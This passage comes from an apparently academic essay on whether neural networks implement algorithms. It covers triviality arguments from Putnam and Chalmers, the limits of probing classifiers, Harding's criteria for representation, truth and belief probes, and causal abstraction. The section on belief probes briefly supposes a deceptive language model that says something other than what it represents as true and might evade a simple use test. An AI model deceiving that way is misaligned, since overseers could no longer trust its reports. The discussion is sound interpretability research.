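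Chalmers starts by requiring that the mapping also hold in circumstances that did not occur. If the automaton goes from A to B, then the system must move to a state assigned to B however it came to be in a state assigned to A. Putnam's rock fails this condition for two reasons. First, a slightly different environment could have knocked it off course. Putnam had answered that someone who knew all the laws of nature could calculate the rock's next state from its present one, but the calculation also uses the conditions around the rock during the next minute, which is not allowed. Second, an automaton usually has states that do not come up in a particular run. Suppose ours also goes from C to D and from D back to C. Putnam's mapping matches only a trace of the automaton, the record of a single run, so it does not specify which states of the rock would count as C or ensure that D would follow.

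Chalmers then shows that a very simple system can meet this condition. It needs a clock that runs reliably whatever happens around it, and a dial, which can be anything that stays as we set it, such as marks on a rock. With the dial at 1, the system passes through four combined states of clock and dial, which we assign to A, B, A and B. With the dial at 2, it would have passed through four others, which we assign to C, D, C and D. Every "would have" statement is now true. (The clock needs infinitely many states so that each one has a successor.) The condition excludes systems that behave unreliably, but it does little to restrict the mapping. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) likewise notes Putnam's argument that anyone free to group states arbitrarily can map the counterfactuals too.

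Chalmers traces the problem to the kind of automaton used. Without inputs, an automaton can only run through a sequence of states and end in a loop, so a physical system has very little structure to match. Inputs allow the sequence to branch, and a clock can't match that because it doesn't branch. But a system that records every input will be in a different state after each possible history, and we can map each of those states to the state the automaton would have reached. With such a memory and a dial, the machine that always outputs zero also implements the one that tests for primes. Chalmers points out that a functionalist who relied on these automata would have to say that two people with the same behaviour have the same mind, as long as both carry a dial and a video camera to record their inputs.

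Other critics think the condition requires something irrelevant. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's result, that over a limited time every open system implements the trace of an automaton executing a program. Bishop asks why a person's consciousness at a given moment should depend on what their brain would have done with inputs it never received. Tim Maudlin raised a similar question in 1989, and Chalmers agrees that it deserves a full treatment. The question is a hard one about consciousness, but it gives little reason to drop the condition as a requirement on explanations in Woodward's sense, because those must answer what-if questions and a trace contains no answers to them.

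### Separate parts for separate components

Chalmers's own solution uses automata whose states have parts. The state of a combinatorial state automaton is a list of components, such as the squares of a tape or the cells of a grid, and a rule determines each component's next value from the current values. A physical system implements the automaton only if each component corresponds to a different region of the system and the "would have" statements hold for every combination of values.

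Two clocks side by side show what this adds. Suppose an automaton has two components, each 0 or 1, that swap values at every step. Starting from (1, 0), it goes to (0, 1) and back. The first clock represents the first component, with s1 and s3 standing for 1 and the other two states for 0. The second clock represents the second component, with s1 and s3 standing for 0 and the other two states for 1. If both clocks start at s1, the pair goes through (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), as the automaton does.

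Suppose we reset only the second clock, so that the first is at s1 and the second at s2, which represents (1, 1). Swapping two equal values changes nothing, so the automaton should stay at (1, 1). But the clocks move to s2 and s3, which represent (0, 0). The mapping is therefore wrong, although no ordinary run would have revealed it. The clocks do implement a different automaton, in which each component flips at every step.

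Resetting one clock to a value from another moment is in effect an interchange intervention. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) responds to Putnam in a similar way, arguing that an arbitrary mapping fails because the rock is not organised to update the variables we would intervene on. This response works only if something other than the mapping determines the variables, because if we may choose them afterwards, we can choose ones that the rock does update.

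The memory trick no longer works easily either. If each component keeps its own record of the inputs, its next value depends only on that record, whereas the automaton usually requires it to depend on the other components as well. To get every combination right, each component would have to record the previous state of all the components. With three components, the system would triple in size at every step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger. Chalmers concludes that no realistic system could implement a complex automaton in this way. He admits that such a system is logically possible and that it would wrongly count as an implementation under his definition. He suggests adding that a uniform mechanism must underlie each transition, but leaves open how to make this precise.

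This reply restricts the mapping, mainly by requiring separate regions for separate components. Chalmers shows that if a component may correspond to any grouping of the states of the whole system, his definition loses its extra structure and reduces to the earlier one. But he suspects that the requirement is too strict, because a computer with virtual memory moves its data around, so the same component may be in different places at different times. He thinks some weaker kind of independence might be enough, but doesn't say which.

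Geiger, Harding and Icard call Chalmers's response compelling, and their handmade network meets the strict version. The 20-degree rotation departs from that version because it spreads each variable over both neurons. Unrestricted alignment maps depart from it much further.

### Natural states and cheap mappings

Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in 2009 that the mapping is too free even for automata with components. In Williams's account of the argument, a system is divided into a control system and a transducer layer, which turns outside events into internal signals and internal signals into behaviour. In a person, this layer includes the senses and muscles. We could in principle give a pail of water a new transducer layer that made it respond to the world as a person does. Under such a free mapping, the water would then count as a duplicate of the person's control system, so a functionalist would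 have to say that the pail has a mind. But changing only the transducer layer shouldn't create a mind, so the ordinary pail must already have had one.

One way to block this is to read Chalmers's condition strictly. On this reading, if many physical states count as the same value of one component, each of them must work properly with every state that counts as a value of another component. Godfrey-Smith thinks this demands too much. Bodies age, and nobody expects a body part as it was in childhood to work properly with other parts as they are in old age.

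He looks instead at which states we may group together. If the states assigned to A must share a physical property, we can no longer form a state such as "s1 or s3" just because it makes the system match the automaton. A digital circuit meets this requirement easily, since all the states that count as 1 have voltages in the same range. Like the requirement of separate regions, this restricts the mapping. Schiller's *The Swapping Constraint* develops another restriction on when two physical states may count as the same computational state.

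Chalmers had already rejected the appeal to natural states. He thinks that if it is an objective matter whether something has a mind, the distinction between natural and unnatural states must be objective too, and he sees no suitable objective distinction. Goodman's "grue" raised the same problem for theories of explanation. The appeal is also a problem for functionalists, who had hoped to describe the mind without saying what it is made of. If physical similarity decides which states count as the same, they have to give up part of that independence.

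Computer science offers a way to restrict mappings without deciding which states are natural. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, considers the claim that a waterfall computes whatever we like. To use the waterfall to play chess, we would have to translate each position into a state of the water and then translate a later state back into a move. If the translation takes as much computation as finding a good move, the waterfall has contributed nothing. The claim has content only if the translator could not have solved the problem without the waterfall. This test explains what was wrong with the clock in the table, where the person writing the mapping did all the computation. The test is less useful for a single short run, because any mapping of four states is a tiny table. It needs a task that we can make harder, so that we can compare how fast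 the computation needed for the translation grows with how fast the computation needed to solve the task directly grows.

### Representation and function

Some philosophers hold that a physical system computes only if its states represent something. On this view, a calculator adds because its states stand for numbers, while a wall doesn't compute because its molecules stand for nothing. Shagrir defends a semantic account of this kind in *The Nature of Physical Computation*.

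A simple circuit shows what such an account can add. It has two inputs, and its output is 5 volts if both inputs are at 5 volts and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts means "true", the output is true only when both inputs are, so the circuit computes "and". If 0 volts means "true", the output is true when at least one input is, so the same circuit computes "or". The physical facts are the same under both readings, so no condition on causes or regions can decide between them. Williams therefore separates the problem of whether a system has a given structure at all from the problem of which computation that structure performs. Triviality arguments often conflate the two, and she argues that semantic accounts can solve only the second.

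How much a semantic account restricts the mapping depends on which states have meanings. If only the inputs and outputs do, we can exclude the wall, but we can still group a calculator's internal states as we like. If each internal state also has its own meaning, the mapping has to respect it. But then we need a way to find out what an internal state means without relying on the mapping, and researchers studying neural networks usually don't have one.

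Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account uses "function" in the biological sense, as in the heart's function of pumping blood. A computing system is a mechanism whose function is to manipulate certain states according to a rule that depends on differences between the states and not on their material. Ritchie and Piccinini (2018), in *Computational implementation*, begin by observing that digital computers compute and rocks seem not to. The account explains this well, because a rock has no such function. It also somewhat limits which states we can map, since the parts of the mechanism must respond to them. But it mainly sorts systems into those that compute and those that don't. A language model trained to predict text presumably computes by this standard, and two researchers who disagree about which algorithm it uses can both accept that.

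*Computational Implementation* (2016) declines to define implementation. Nobody has managed to define concepts such as cause, person and knowledge either, and we use them without trouble. This avoids the triviality arguments, since they all start from a definition on which some kind of mapping is sufficient for implementation. However, it provides no test of whether a given mapping is a good one.

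### Is a little triviality harmless?

Almost everyone accepts that a system can implement more than one automaton. Chalmers notes that every system implements the automaton with a single state, and most implement one with two states. Ronald Chrisley thought the brain might implement infinitely many automata and that computational descriptions could still be sound. Williams reports that Paul Schweizer goes further. There are also countless ways to map the positive integers onto physical objects, and nobody worries about those because context decides which of them matter.

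The remaining freedom may still be a problem for theories of the mind. Shagrir (2012) argues in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that even theories that avoid Putnam's conclusion allow a single system to implement several complex automata at once. If each automaton is sufficient for a mind, one brain could have several minds. Chalmers is willing to accept this in some cases, such as a powerful computer running two intelligent programs.

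The case for harmlessness is stronger for explanation, as a comparison with counting helps show. Gottlob Frege pointed out in 1884 that a pile of playing cards has no number until we say what to count, since it may be one pack or 52 cards. Counting still isn't trivial, because once we choose to count cards, 51 is wrong. Similarly, once we fix which physical states count as A and which as B, whether a system goes from A to B is a factual question.

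Suppose we explain a robot's path through a maze by saying that it follows a certain search algorithm. If we may choose how to map the robot's movements to the algorithm's steps after watching the robot, we can find an algorithm that fits any path. If we choose the mapping first, the explanation can be wrong, because the robot may turn left where the algorithm would turn right. The comparison with counting works only if we choose the mapping first, because people know what a card is before they start to count. Researchers who fit an alignment map to a trained network are closer to choosing the mapping afterwards.

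## What does it show when a probe can read a property from a network?

A probe is a linking assumption that a researcher fits to data. For example, to look for parts of speech in a language model, we train a probe that takes one layer's activation vector for a word and outputs a probability for each part of speech. The loss for each word is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the probe gives the correct label, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit and 1/8 gives three bits. Gradient descent makes the average loss as small as it can.

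We then test the probe on sentences it was not trained on. A lookup table that pairs activation vectors with answers would fail this test, because it has no entry for a new vector. A probe that passes has found some regular connection between the activations and the parts of speech, and researchers usually say that the layer "encodes" parts of speech. But a powerful probe may have worked out the answer itself, and the network may never use a property even when it is easy to read.

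### A probe without limits

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, examined BERT, a language model from 2018 that gives each word a vector depending on the whole sentence. They describe probing as an attempt to measure mutual information, which is how much our uncertainty about one thing falls when we learn another. If T is the label and R the vector, then

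I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, in bits, and H(T | R) is what remains once we know the vector.

For English parts of speech, H(T) was 3.61 bits, and the probe that Pimentel and colleagues trained on BERT's vectors had an average loss of 0.23 bits. No probe can have an average loss below H(T | R), so the vectors contain at least 3.61 − 0.23 = 3.38 bits of information about the label. A better probe could only raise this estimate, so they reject the common advice to keep probes simple. To measure how much information the vectors contain, we should use the most accurate probe we can train.

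Followed to its end, this reasoning makes probing pointless. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence S and nothing else. According to a theorem called the data-processing inequality, a computation on some data cannot add information about anything outside the data, so

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)).

Now assume that BERT never gives the same vector to words in two different sentences. This is very plausible if we ignore rounding, because there are far more possible vectors than sentences. Someone could then in principle work backwards from the vectors to the sentence. Working backwards is also a computation, so it cannot add information either:

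I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; S).

The two quantities must therefore be equal. A perfect probe would recover exactly as much information about parts of speech from BERT as the sentence contains, and we can know this without looking inside BERT.

The argument relies only on BERT's vectors all being different. Pimentel and colleagues note that vectors drawn at random would almost certainly be different too. An unlimited probe would therefore do equally well on an untrained network, as long as that network gave different inputs different vectors. With such a probe, "this layer encodes parts of speech" is a trivial explanation.

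Some networks do discard information. In the handmade network for hierarchical equality, the inputs (3, 3, 5, 8) and (4, 4, 5, 8) both produce the first-layer activations (0, 0, 0, 3), so no probe on that layer could recover the first input number. We can therefore learn more when a very strong probe fails than when it succeeds.

Pimentel and colleagues also compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. For parts of speech, BERT's vectors yielded more information in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, they did better in all eleven, but the largest gain, in English, was 12% of the initial uncertainty. In Turkish, BERT's vectors did worse on parts of speech by 4.2%. This could not happen with perfect probes, because the word can be recovered from its BERT vector. Real probes have limited training data and miss some of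 the information in the vectors. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should study how easy information is to extract, though they did not define ease.

### Information for a limited reader

Earlier the same year, *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) had defined usable information. It starts with the example of an intercepted message in code. The message is useless to anyone who can't break the code, but by the usual measure it has as much information about the enemy's plans as the original, because someone with unlimited computation could decode it.

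They therefore define information relative to a family V of functions that the reader may use to make predictions. Let H_V(Y | X) be the smallest average loss that any function in V can achieve when it predicts Y from X, and H_V(Y) the smallest when it has to predict Y without X. The usable information is the difference,

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Suppose c and d are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and we want to know whether they are equal. The uncertainty is one bit. Let V contain only functions that turn a weighted sum of their inputs into a probability. Given c and d, the best such function always outputs 1/2, so the usable information is zero. The handmade network's first layer computes max(0, c − d) and max(0, d − c), whose sum is 0 if c and d are equal and 1 if they are not. Functions in V can extract the whole bit from these two activations.

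Xu and colleagues say that computation can create usable information, and they think the layers of a neural network do this. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, since the computation only makes existing information more usable. By this account, we do learn something about the layer from the probe result in the example, because a linear probe fails on the inputs and succeeds one step later.

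This reply to Pimentel and colleagues depends entirely on the restriction to V. If V contains every function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information, and the unlimited-probe argument applies again. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls usable information "observer-relative". This is fine when we know the observer, as a codemaker roughly knows what computers the enemy has. In a neural network, however, the relevant observer is the rest of the network, and nobody knows in advance how later layers use the outputs of earlier ones.

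A probe is the best function that training could find in a large family, using labels that the network may never have received, while the network's later layers are one fixed function. Usable information therefore measures what some function in that family could extract, which the later layers might not use.

Researchers have tried to limit what probes can learn on their own. Counting a probe's layers is a poor way to do this because, as Pimentel and colleagues observe, a single hidden layer can represent almost any function if it is wide enough. *Pareto Probing* (2020) shows that experimenters can game a score based only on accuracy or only on simplicity, and recommends treating probing as a trade-off between the two. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures only what a layer adds to a baseline. Other methods test whether the same probe can learn arbitrary labels (a control task) or measure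 how long a description the probe needs. All of these methods make it harder for the probe to compute the property itself, but none tests whether the network uses what the probe reads.

### Properties the task never needed

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a task for which a certain property was useless, then probed the networks for that property. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. From 392,702 training pairs they selected the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied in this set, it couldn't help with the task. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on an equal number of pairs from the full set.

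They then probed both groups for tense, using sentences in the past and the present. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.93% of the time when the network had been trained normally and 82.79% when it had been trained on the past tense alone. Guessing would give 50%. The results for whether the subject was singular or plural were also close, at 79.53% and 78.81%.

Much of this information came from the word vectors the networks started with, which had already been trained on other text and differ between "walks" and "walked". When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the accuracy for tense fell to about 63%, again almost the same in both groups. In an artificial task, networks were given two strings of letters and had to output whether both began with the same letter. The letter "c" appeared at random in half of the strings and was irrelevant to the answer,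 but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Networks with smaller vectors kept less of this irrelevant information. The networks in these experiments were small by present standards, and larger ones have more room for properties that their task doesn't require.

Ravichander and colleagues conclude that a probe can't tell us what a network relies on. Finding that out requires changing the activations.

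### Removing the property

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed removing a property from the activations and measuring how much worse the network performs. They trained a linear probe on BERT's last layer, deleted the directions the probe used, and repeated this with new probes on what was left until no linear probe did better than always giving the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered vectors. Since deleting any directions may do damage, they also tested the effect of deleting the same number of random directions. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

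| Property | Probe accuracy | Always giving the commonest label | Directions deleted | Word prediction before | After deleting the property | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.00 | 11.44 | 738 | 94.12 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.34 | 31.76 | 264 | 94.12 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Type of name | 93.53 | 86.09 | 133 | 94.00 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
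| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 59.25 | 36 | 94.00 | 94.21 | 93.75 |

A probe can read where phrases start quite well, but BERT predicts words just as well after that information is deleted. Deleting part-of-speech information harms the predictions much more than deleting random directions does. The result for grammatical relations shows little, because the procedure deleted 738 of the vector's 768 dimensions, and almost any deletion that large ruins the predictions. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much deleting the property harmed BERT's predictions.

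These results depend on the task and the layer. The predictions in the table are so accurate because BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 57.71%. Removing phrase starts lowered it to 56.89%, and removing random directions lowered it to 57.46%, so phrase starts may matter slightly when the word is hidden. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer needs them by the last.

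Amnesic probing assumes that the probe picks out only the property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this assumption can fail even when features specific to the property would let the probe predict it perfectly. To see why, suppose a network describes each person by two numbers, one for profession and one for gender, and decides between two professions using only the sign of the profession number.

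| Person | Profession number | Gender number | Sum | Profession number after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Woman 2 | −1 | 3 | 2 | −2 |
| Man 1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Man 2 | 1 | −3 | −2 | 2 |

The gender number alone separates the women from the men, but the closest people are only 1 away from the dividing line. The sum of the two numbers also separates them, and puts everyone about 1.41 away from the line. Common training methods tend to find the wider gap, so the probe for gender learns the sum. To delete that direction, we subtract half the sum from each number. Woman 1 and man 1 have different professions, but their profession numbers are now both zero, so the network gives them the same output. Amnesic probing would lead us to conclude wrongly that the network had used gender.

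Kumar and colleagues found the same thing in trained networks. They built a classifier that doesn't use negation words such as "never" to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, so deleting "negation" should not have affected it. But whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the probe's data, repeated deletion reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. On an artificial dataset, stopping the deletion early left a classifier more dependent on the supposedly deleted property than it had been before.

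This weakens the result for parts of speech in BERT more than the one for phrase starts. Deleting random directions controls for how much the procedure removes, but not for other useful features mixed in with the property being probed. As a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT back the correct parts of speech and retrained its output step. Accuracy rose to 97.26%, so the labels were enough to make up for the damage. They accept that the deletion may still have removed other things. Phrase starts don't raise this problem, because deleting them did no damage. But the procedure deletes only what a linear probe can find, so BERT might still have had the information in another form.

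### Harding's three criteria

Philosophers have long distinguished carrying information from representing. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the examples of smoke, which carries information about fire, and a thermometer, which carries information about temperature. On this distinction, a successful probe shows that a network's activations carry information about a property, but this isn't enough to show that they represent it. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) draws on the philosophy of cognitive science for three criteria for representation: the activations must carry information about the property, the system must use this information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property in a particular case.

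Harding proposes one test for whether activations carry information about a property and another for whether the model uses it. Activations carry the information if researchers can train a successful probe for the property. To test for use, we change the activations so that every plausible probe for the property becomes less certain, while probes for other properties give roughly the same results. If the model uses the information, its output should then get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" by giving "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If we remove the information that the subject is singular, the two should become about equally likely. If the model switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", the output is worse, but the model still distinguishes singular from plural.

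To test whether a model misrepresents something, we start from a mistake it makes. Suppose it rates "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and we suspect that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. We change the activations so that the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, and we leave everything else unchanged. If the model then rates the sentence as more acceptable, our suspicion was right.

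The result for parts of speech in BERT easily passes the first test, since the probe was right 92.34% of the time. The evidence on the second test is incomplete. Word prediction became less accurate, but that doesn't show that BERT began to choose words with the wrong part of speech, as it should have if it had lost only that property. Random deletion didn't ensure that other properties stayed the same, either. Amnesic probing can't be used for the third test, because it deletes a property instead of replacing it with a different value. These results make part of speech a good candidate for a representation in BERT, but they don't establish that it is one.

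Philosophers disagree about whether misrepresentation belongs on the list. Harding includes it because people want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. It also objects that Harding defines representation relative to a task, which is acceptable for particular applications but not in a general theory of representation.

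Geiger and colleagues show that saying a network misrepresents something requires choosing between explanations. Imagine a network that solves hierarchical equality except for one pair of different objects, which it treats as equal. We can say that it follows the usual algorithm and misrepresents this pair. We can also write a second algorithm whose variable means "equal, or this particular pair". The second algorithm matches the network perfectly, and under it the network misrepresents nothing. To call the error a misrepresentation, we therefore need a reason to prefer the first algorithm even though it fits less well. They suggest that the first algorithm may be simpler, or that a larger system may treat the network's answer as an error and correct it.

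### Truth and belief

Probes for truth raise the same questions with more at stake. If a probe could read whether a language model represents a statement as true, it might reveal when the model's output contradicts that representation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out what a researcher would have to show before calling such a representation a belief. It names four standards, each of which a model can meet to different degrees.

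An accurate probe must label most true statements true and most false ones false, on subjects where we expect the model to know the answer, because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model does so well. But researchers can only test accuracy on settled facts, where many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained accurate probes on statements like "Paris is the capital of France", none of which contained "not". When Levinstein and Herrmann tested the probes on negated statements, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. This shows that the probes had detected something other than truth.

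Coherence requires a probe's results to fit together. If the probe classifies a statement as true, it should classify the negation as false, and rephrasing the statement should make no difference. We can test this without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a probe shouldn't classify both "the number is even" and "the number is odd" as true. Collin Burns and colleagues had used coherence to find beliefs without labels, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method was fragile too. Coherence alone also can't show that a probe has found truth, because a property such as "believed by most Westerners" can be roughly as coherent.

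Uniformity requires the same way of reading beliefs to work across subjects, so that a probe trained on statements about cities also works on statements about numbers. The evidence Herrmann and Levinstein had was somewhat discouraging. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had found that the direction in the activations that separates true from false could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. A model might track truth differently for different kinds of statements, but then it would have no single representation of truth for us to read.

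The last standard is use, which is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar. If we change a noun from singular to plural, we know which verb form should follow. The effect of a belief, however, depends on what else is going on in the model. An honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs, but they would say different things. Marks and Tegmark asked a model directly whether a statement was true, altered the supposed truth direction, and checked whether the answer changed. This test gives evidence of use in one simple task, but a model that is trying to deceive might behave differently there.

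Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy criterion corresponds to Harding's first criterion, and their use criterion to the second. They consider a separate criterion for misrepresentation redundant here, because anything that represents truth can assign a statement the wrong truth value. Their coherence and uniformity criteria are new, and they help against trivial explanations by restricting the probe. Someone who could choose a different probe for each subject or sentence could make almost any model appear to believe the right things. Requiring one probe to handle negations, rephrasings and unfamiliar subjects leaves much less room to do this. But Herrmann and Levinstein allow the standard for uniformity to change as methods improve, so a more complicated method might read simple statements from one layer and compound statements from another and still count as uniform.

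### Which probes count?

Harding's tests refer to "every plausible probe". If we dropped the word "plausible" and allowed all functions, no intervention could pass the test for use. The test requires every probe to become less certain about the property when we change an activation vector. But however we change the vector, some function reads all the original vectors correctly and is still completely certain about the changed one. So without a restriction on probes, the test could never show that a network uses a property.

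Harding suggests two restrictions on probes, both open to revision, to approximate how the later layers read the activations. A probe should be linear, and no smaller probe of the same kind should perform as well. Harding regards the full list of restrictions as an open problem.

We could also apply the criteria with a single non-linear map. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that shows how much this permits. It solves hierarchical equality with two inner components. The first records whether a = b, but nothing depends on it. The second computes the final answer in one step, and the output copies it. No component records whether c = d. But the final answer is true exactly when a = b and c = d are both true or both false, so c = d exactly when the two components have the same value. We can therefore define *left* as the first component and *right* as whether the two components have the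 same value.

On the input (3, 3, 5, 8), the first component is true and the second false. They disagree, so *right* is false, which is correct. *Right* carries information about whether c = d. To make *right* true without changing *left*, we set the second component to true. The output becomes true, as it would under the usual algorithm, so the circuit appears to use *right*. The changed state also represents 5 and 8 as equal, which makes the output wrong, so misrepresentation is possible too. The circuit seems to meet all three criteria for a variable that none of its parts computes.

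One objection is that this intervention also changes the information about the final answer, which Harding's test requires us to leave unchanged. With unrestricted probes, the same objection would apply to a network that really does compare c with d, because the final answer can be worked out from *left* and *right* in any network that contains both. Linear probes separate the two cases, since no weighted sum of the circuit's two components shows whether they agree. Harding's criteria can reject a property that a network ignores, but only after we have decided which maps from activations to properties are allowed.

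## Can any network be matched to any algorithm?

A successful probe does not show that a network uses the information the probe finds, so researchers turned to interventions. An interchange intervention tests whether the network uses it, but the result depends on an alignment map, which determines what part of the activations to swap. In 2025 Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map may be any invertible function, a network that solves a task matches every algorithm that solves it, provided the network is large enough and gives different inputs different activations. They also trained such maps and got excellent scores on networks that cannot do the task.

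### What counts as a match

The theory of causal abstraction treats both networks and algorithms as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule for computing its value from other variables. The variables in a network are its neurons. The variables in the usual algorithm for hierarchical equality are the four objects, plus *left*, *right* and the answer. We run a model by computing the values one after another. We intervene on it by replacing a variable's rule with a fixed value and running the model again.

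Comparing a network N with an algorithm A takes two translations. One, written τ, turns a complete state of the network into a complete state of the algorithm. The other, ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* requires that for every intervention i that ω can translate,

τ(Run(N, i)) = Run(A, ω(i)).

We must get the same values whether we intervene on the network, run it and translate the final state, or translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm.

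In a constructive abstraction, we build τ by dividing the neurons into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable of the algorithm, and choosing a function for each group that turns its activations into a value of the variable. We may leave some neurons out. In the handmade network, for example, the group for *left* is the first two neurons of the first layer, and the function gives "true" when both activations are zero. These choices also fix ω, so we can check whether the equation holds.

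Trained networks rarely divide up this neatly, so we may have to apply an alignment map first and then group the new coordinates instead of neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard call this combination "abstraction-under-translation" and propose it as a definition of implementation. A network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network after we apply some function from a class C to it. The definition doesn't specify C, which might contain only linear functions or every invertible function.

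Sutter and colleagues add two conditions that fit what researchers do in practice. They do not re-describe inputs or outputs, so the network's answer is the one it gives the highest probability. They also overwrite variables only with values that arise on some input or after another permitted swap. No alignment map can then change an ordinary run, because if we re-describe the activations, swap nothing and convert them back, we get the original activations and the same answer. A network can therefore match only algorithms that give the same answers as it does.

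Since trained networks rarely match an algorithm exactly, *Causal Abstraction* also defines approximate matches. We choose how often to try each intervention, measure the difference between the two sides of the equation each time, and summarise these differences in one number. Interchange intervention accuracy is the simplest version. The result depends on which interventions we include.

In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) note that there is no consensus on which notion of causal abstraction suits which situation. They propose a stricter notion, in which each rule of the algorithm must correspond to particular components of the network that carry out the same step. They leave open how often typical examples would meet this condition.

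### Learning the map

Geiger, Wu and colleagues find a map with a procedure called distributed alignment search. We choose a layer and the number of coordinates for each variable, and we start with an arbitrary map. We then pick a base input and a source input, and run the algorithm on the base input with, say, the value of *right* taken from the source. The algorithm's answer is our target. We make the same swap in the network, using the current map. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network now gives to the target. Gradient descent adjusts the map to reduce this loss, and we repeat with many other pairs of inputs.

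This procedure compares only final answers. We never check directly whether the coordinates for *right* record that c = d. If the loss is low enough, we assume they do.

Sutter and colleagues trained each of their maps for hierarchical equality on 1,280,000 interventions and tested it on 10,000 others.

### A variable that no component computes

An invertible map can supply a variable that the network never computes. One example is the circuit from Geiger, Harding and Icard, which solves hierarchical equality without comparing c with d. Suppose each input is 0 or 1. Component D1 records whether a = b, and D2 computes the final answer, with 1 for true and 0 for false. As before, *left* is D1, and *right* is 1 if D1 = D2 and 0 otherwise.

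| D1 | D2 (and output) | *left* | *right* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each pair of values for D1 and D2 goes with a different pair for *left* and *right*, so the map is invertible.

On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), a and b are equal but c and d are not. D1 is therefore 1, D2 is 0 and the output is 0. In the new description *left* is 1 and *right* is 0, which is correct. If we change *left* to 0 and keep *right* at 0, the table gives D1 = 0 and D2 = 1, so the output becomes 1. The usual algorithm also outputs 1, because *left* and *right* now agree.

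Without the new description the match fails, because overwriting D1 alone has no effect on the output. To change *left*, we also had to flip D2, the component that decides the answer. To fix *left* at 1 for every input, we have to replace D1's rule with the constant 1 and D2's rule with a test of whether c = d. The original circuit had no component that made this comparison by itself, so the intervention adds one.

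It is also hard to say which part of the circuit represents that a = b. D1 carries the information, but changing it has no effect. Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that in such cases the vehicle of the representation must be the operation that puts the circuit into the condition of representing a = b, rather than a component or a set of states.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues found a milder case in a language model they had trained to decide whether one sentence implies another that differs from it in a single word. They found a perfect match for a variable recording whether the first sentence's word entails the second's, as "dog" entails "mammal". But they could split the coordinates for this variable into one part for each word. The model had stored the two words, which determine the relation, rather than the relation itself. In their network for hierarchical equality, they could not split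 *left* and *right* into separate objects this way.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The D1/D2 circuit happened to contain the right ingredients for *right*. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues needs much less. It has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs form a list, even if the list never ends. Sentences and digital images do, but the points on a line don't.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
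3. Every answer remains reachable from every layer. For each answer, there are some activations from which the remaining layers give that answer, without a tie.
4. The network is big enough. It has a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, and at least one spare neuron in each layer.
5. The network already solves the task.

If all five hold, some alignment map makes the network and the algorithm agree after every permitted swap. "Any algorithm" means any algorithm for the network's task. A network that adds numbers does not match an algorithm that multiplies them, because the two disagree even without a swap.

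The assumption that different inputs produce different activations excludes some networks, such as the handmade one, whose first layer discards some information about the input. But Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers, the networks behind most language models, satisfy the assumption with probability 1 when their weights are random. Two inputs could only produce the same activations if some weight had exactly one particular value, and the probability of drawing that value from a continuous range is zero. The proof ignores rounding. In ten tests of the small network they trained on hierarchical equality, each with 1,280,000 random inputs, they never found two inputs with the same activations.

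The assumption about reachable answers can also fail. Some language models can never rank certain words in their vocabulary first, whatever the activations. Earlier research suggests this is rare in practice.

### A lookup table for four inputs

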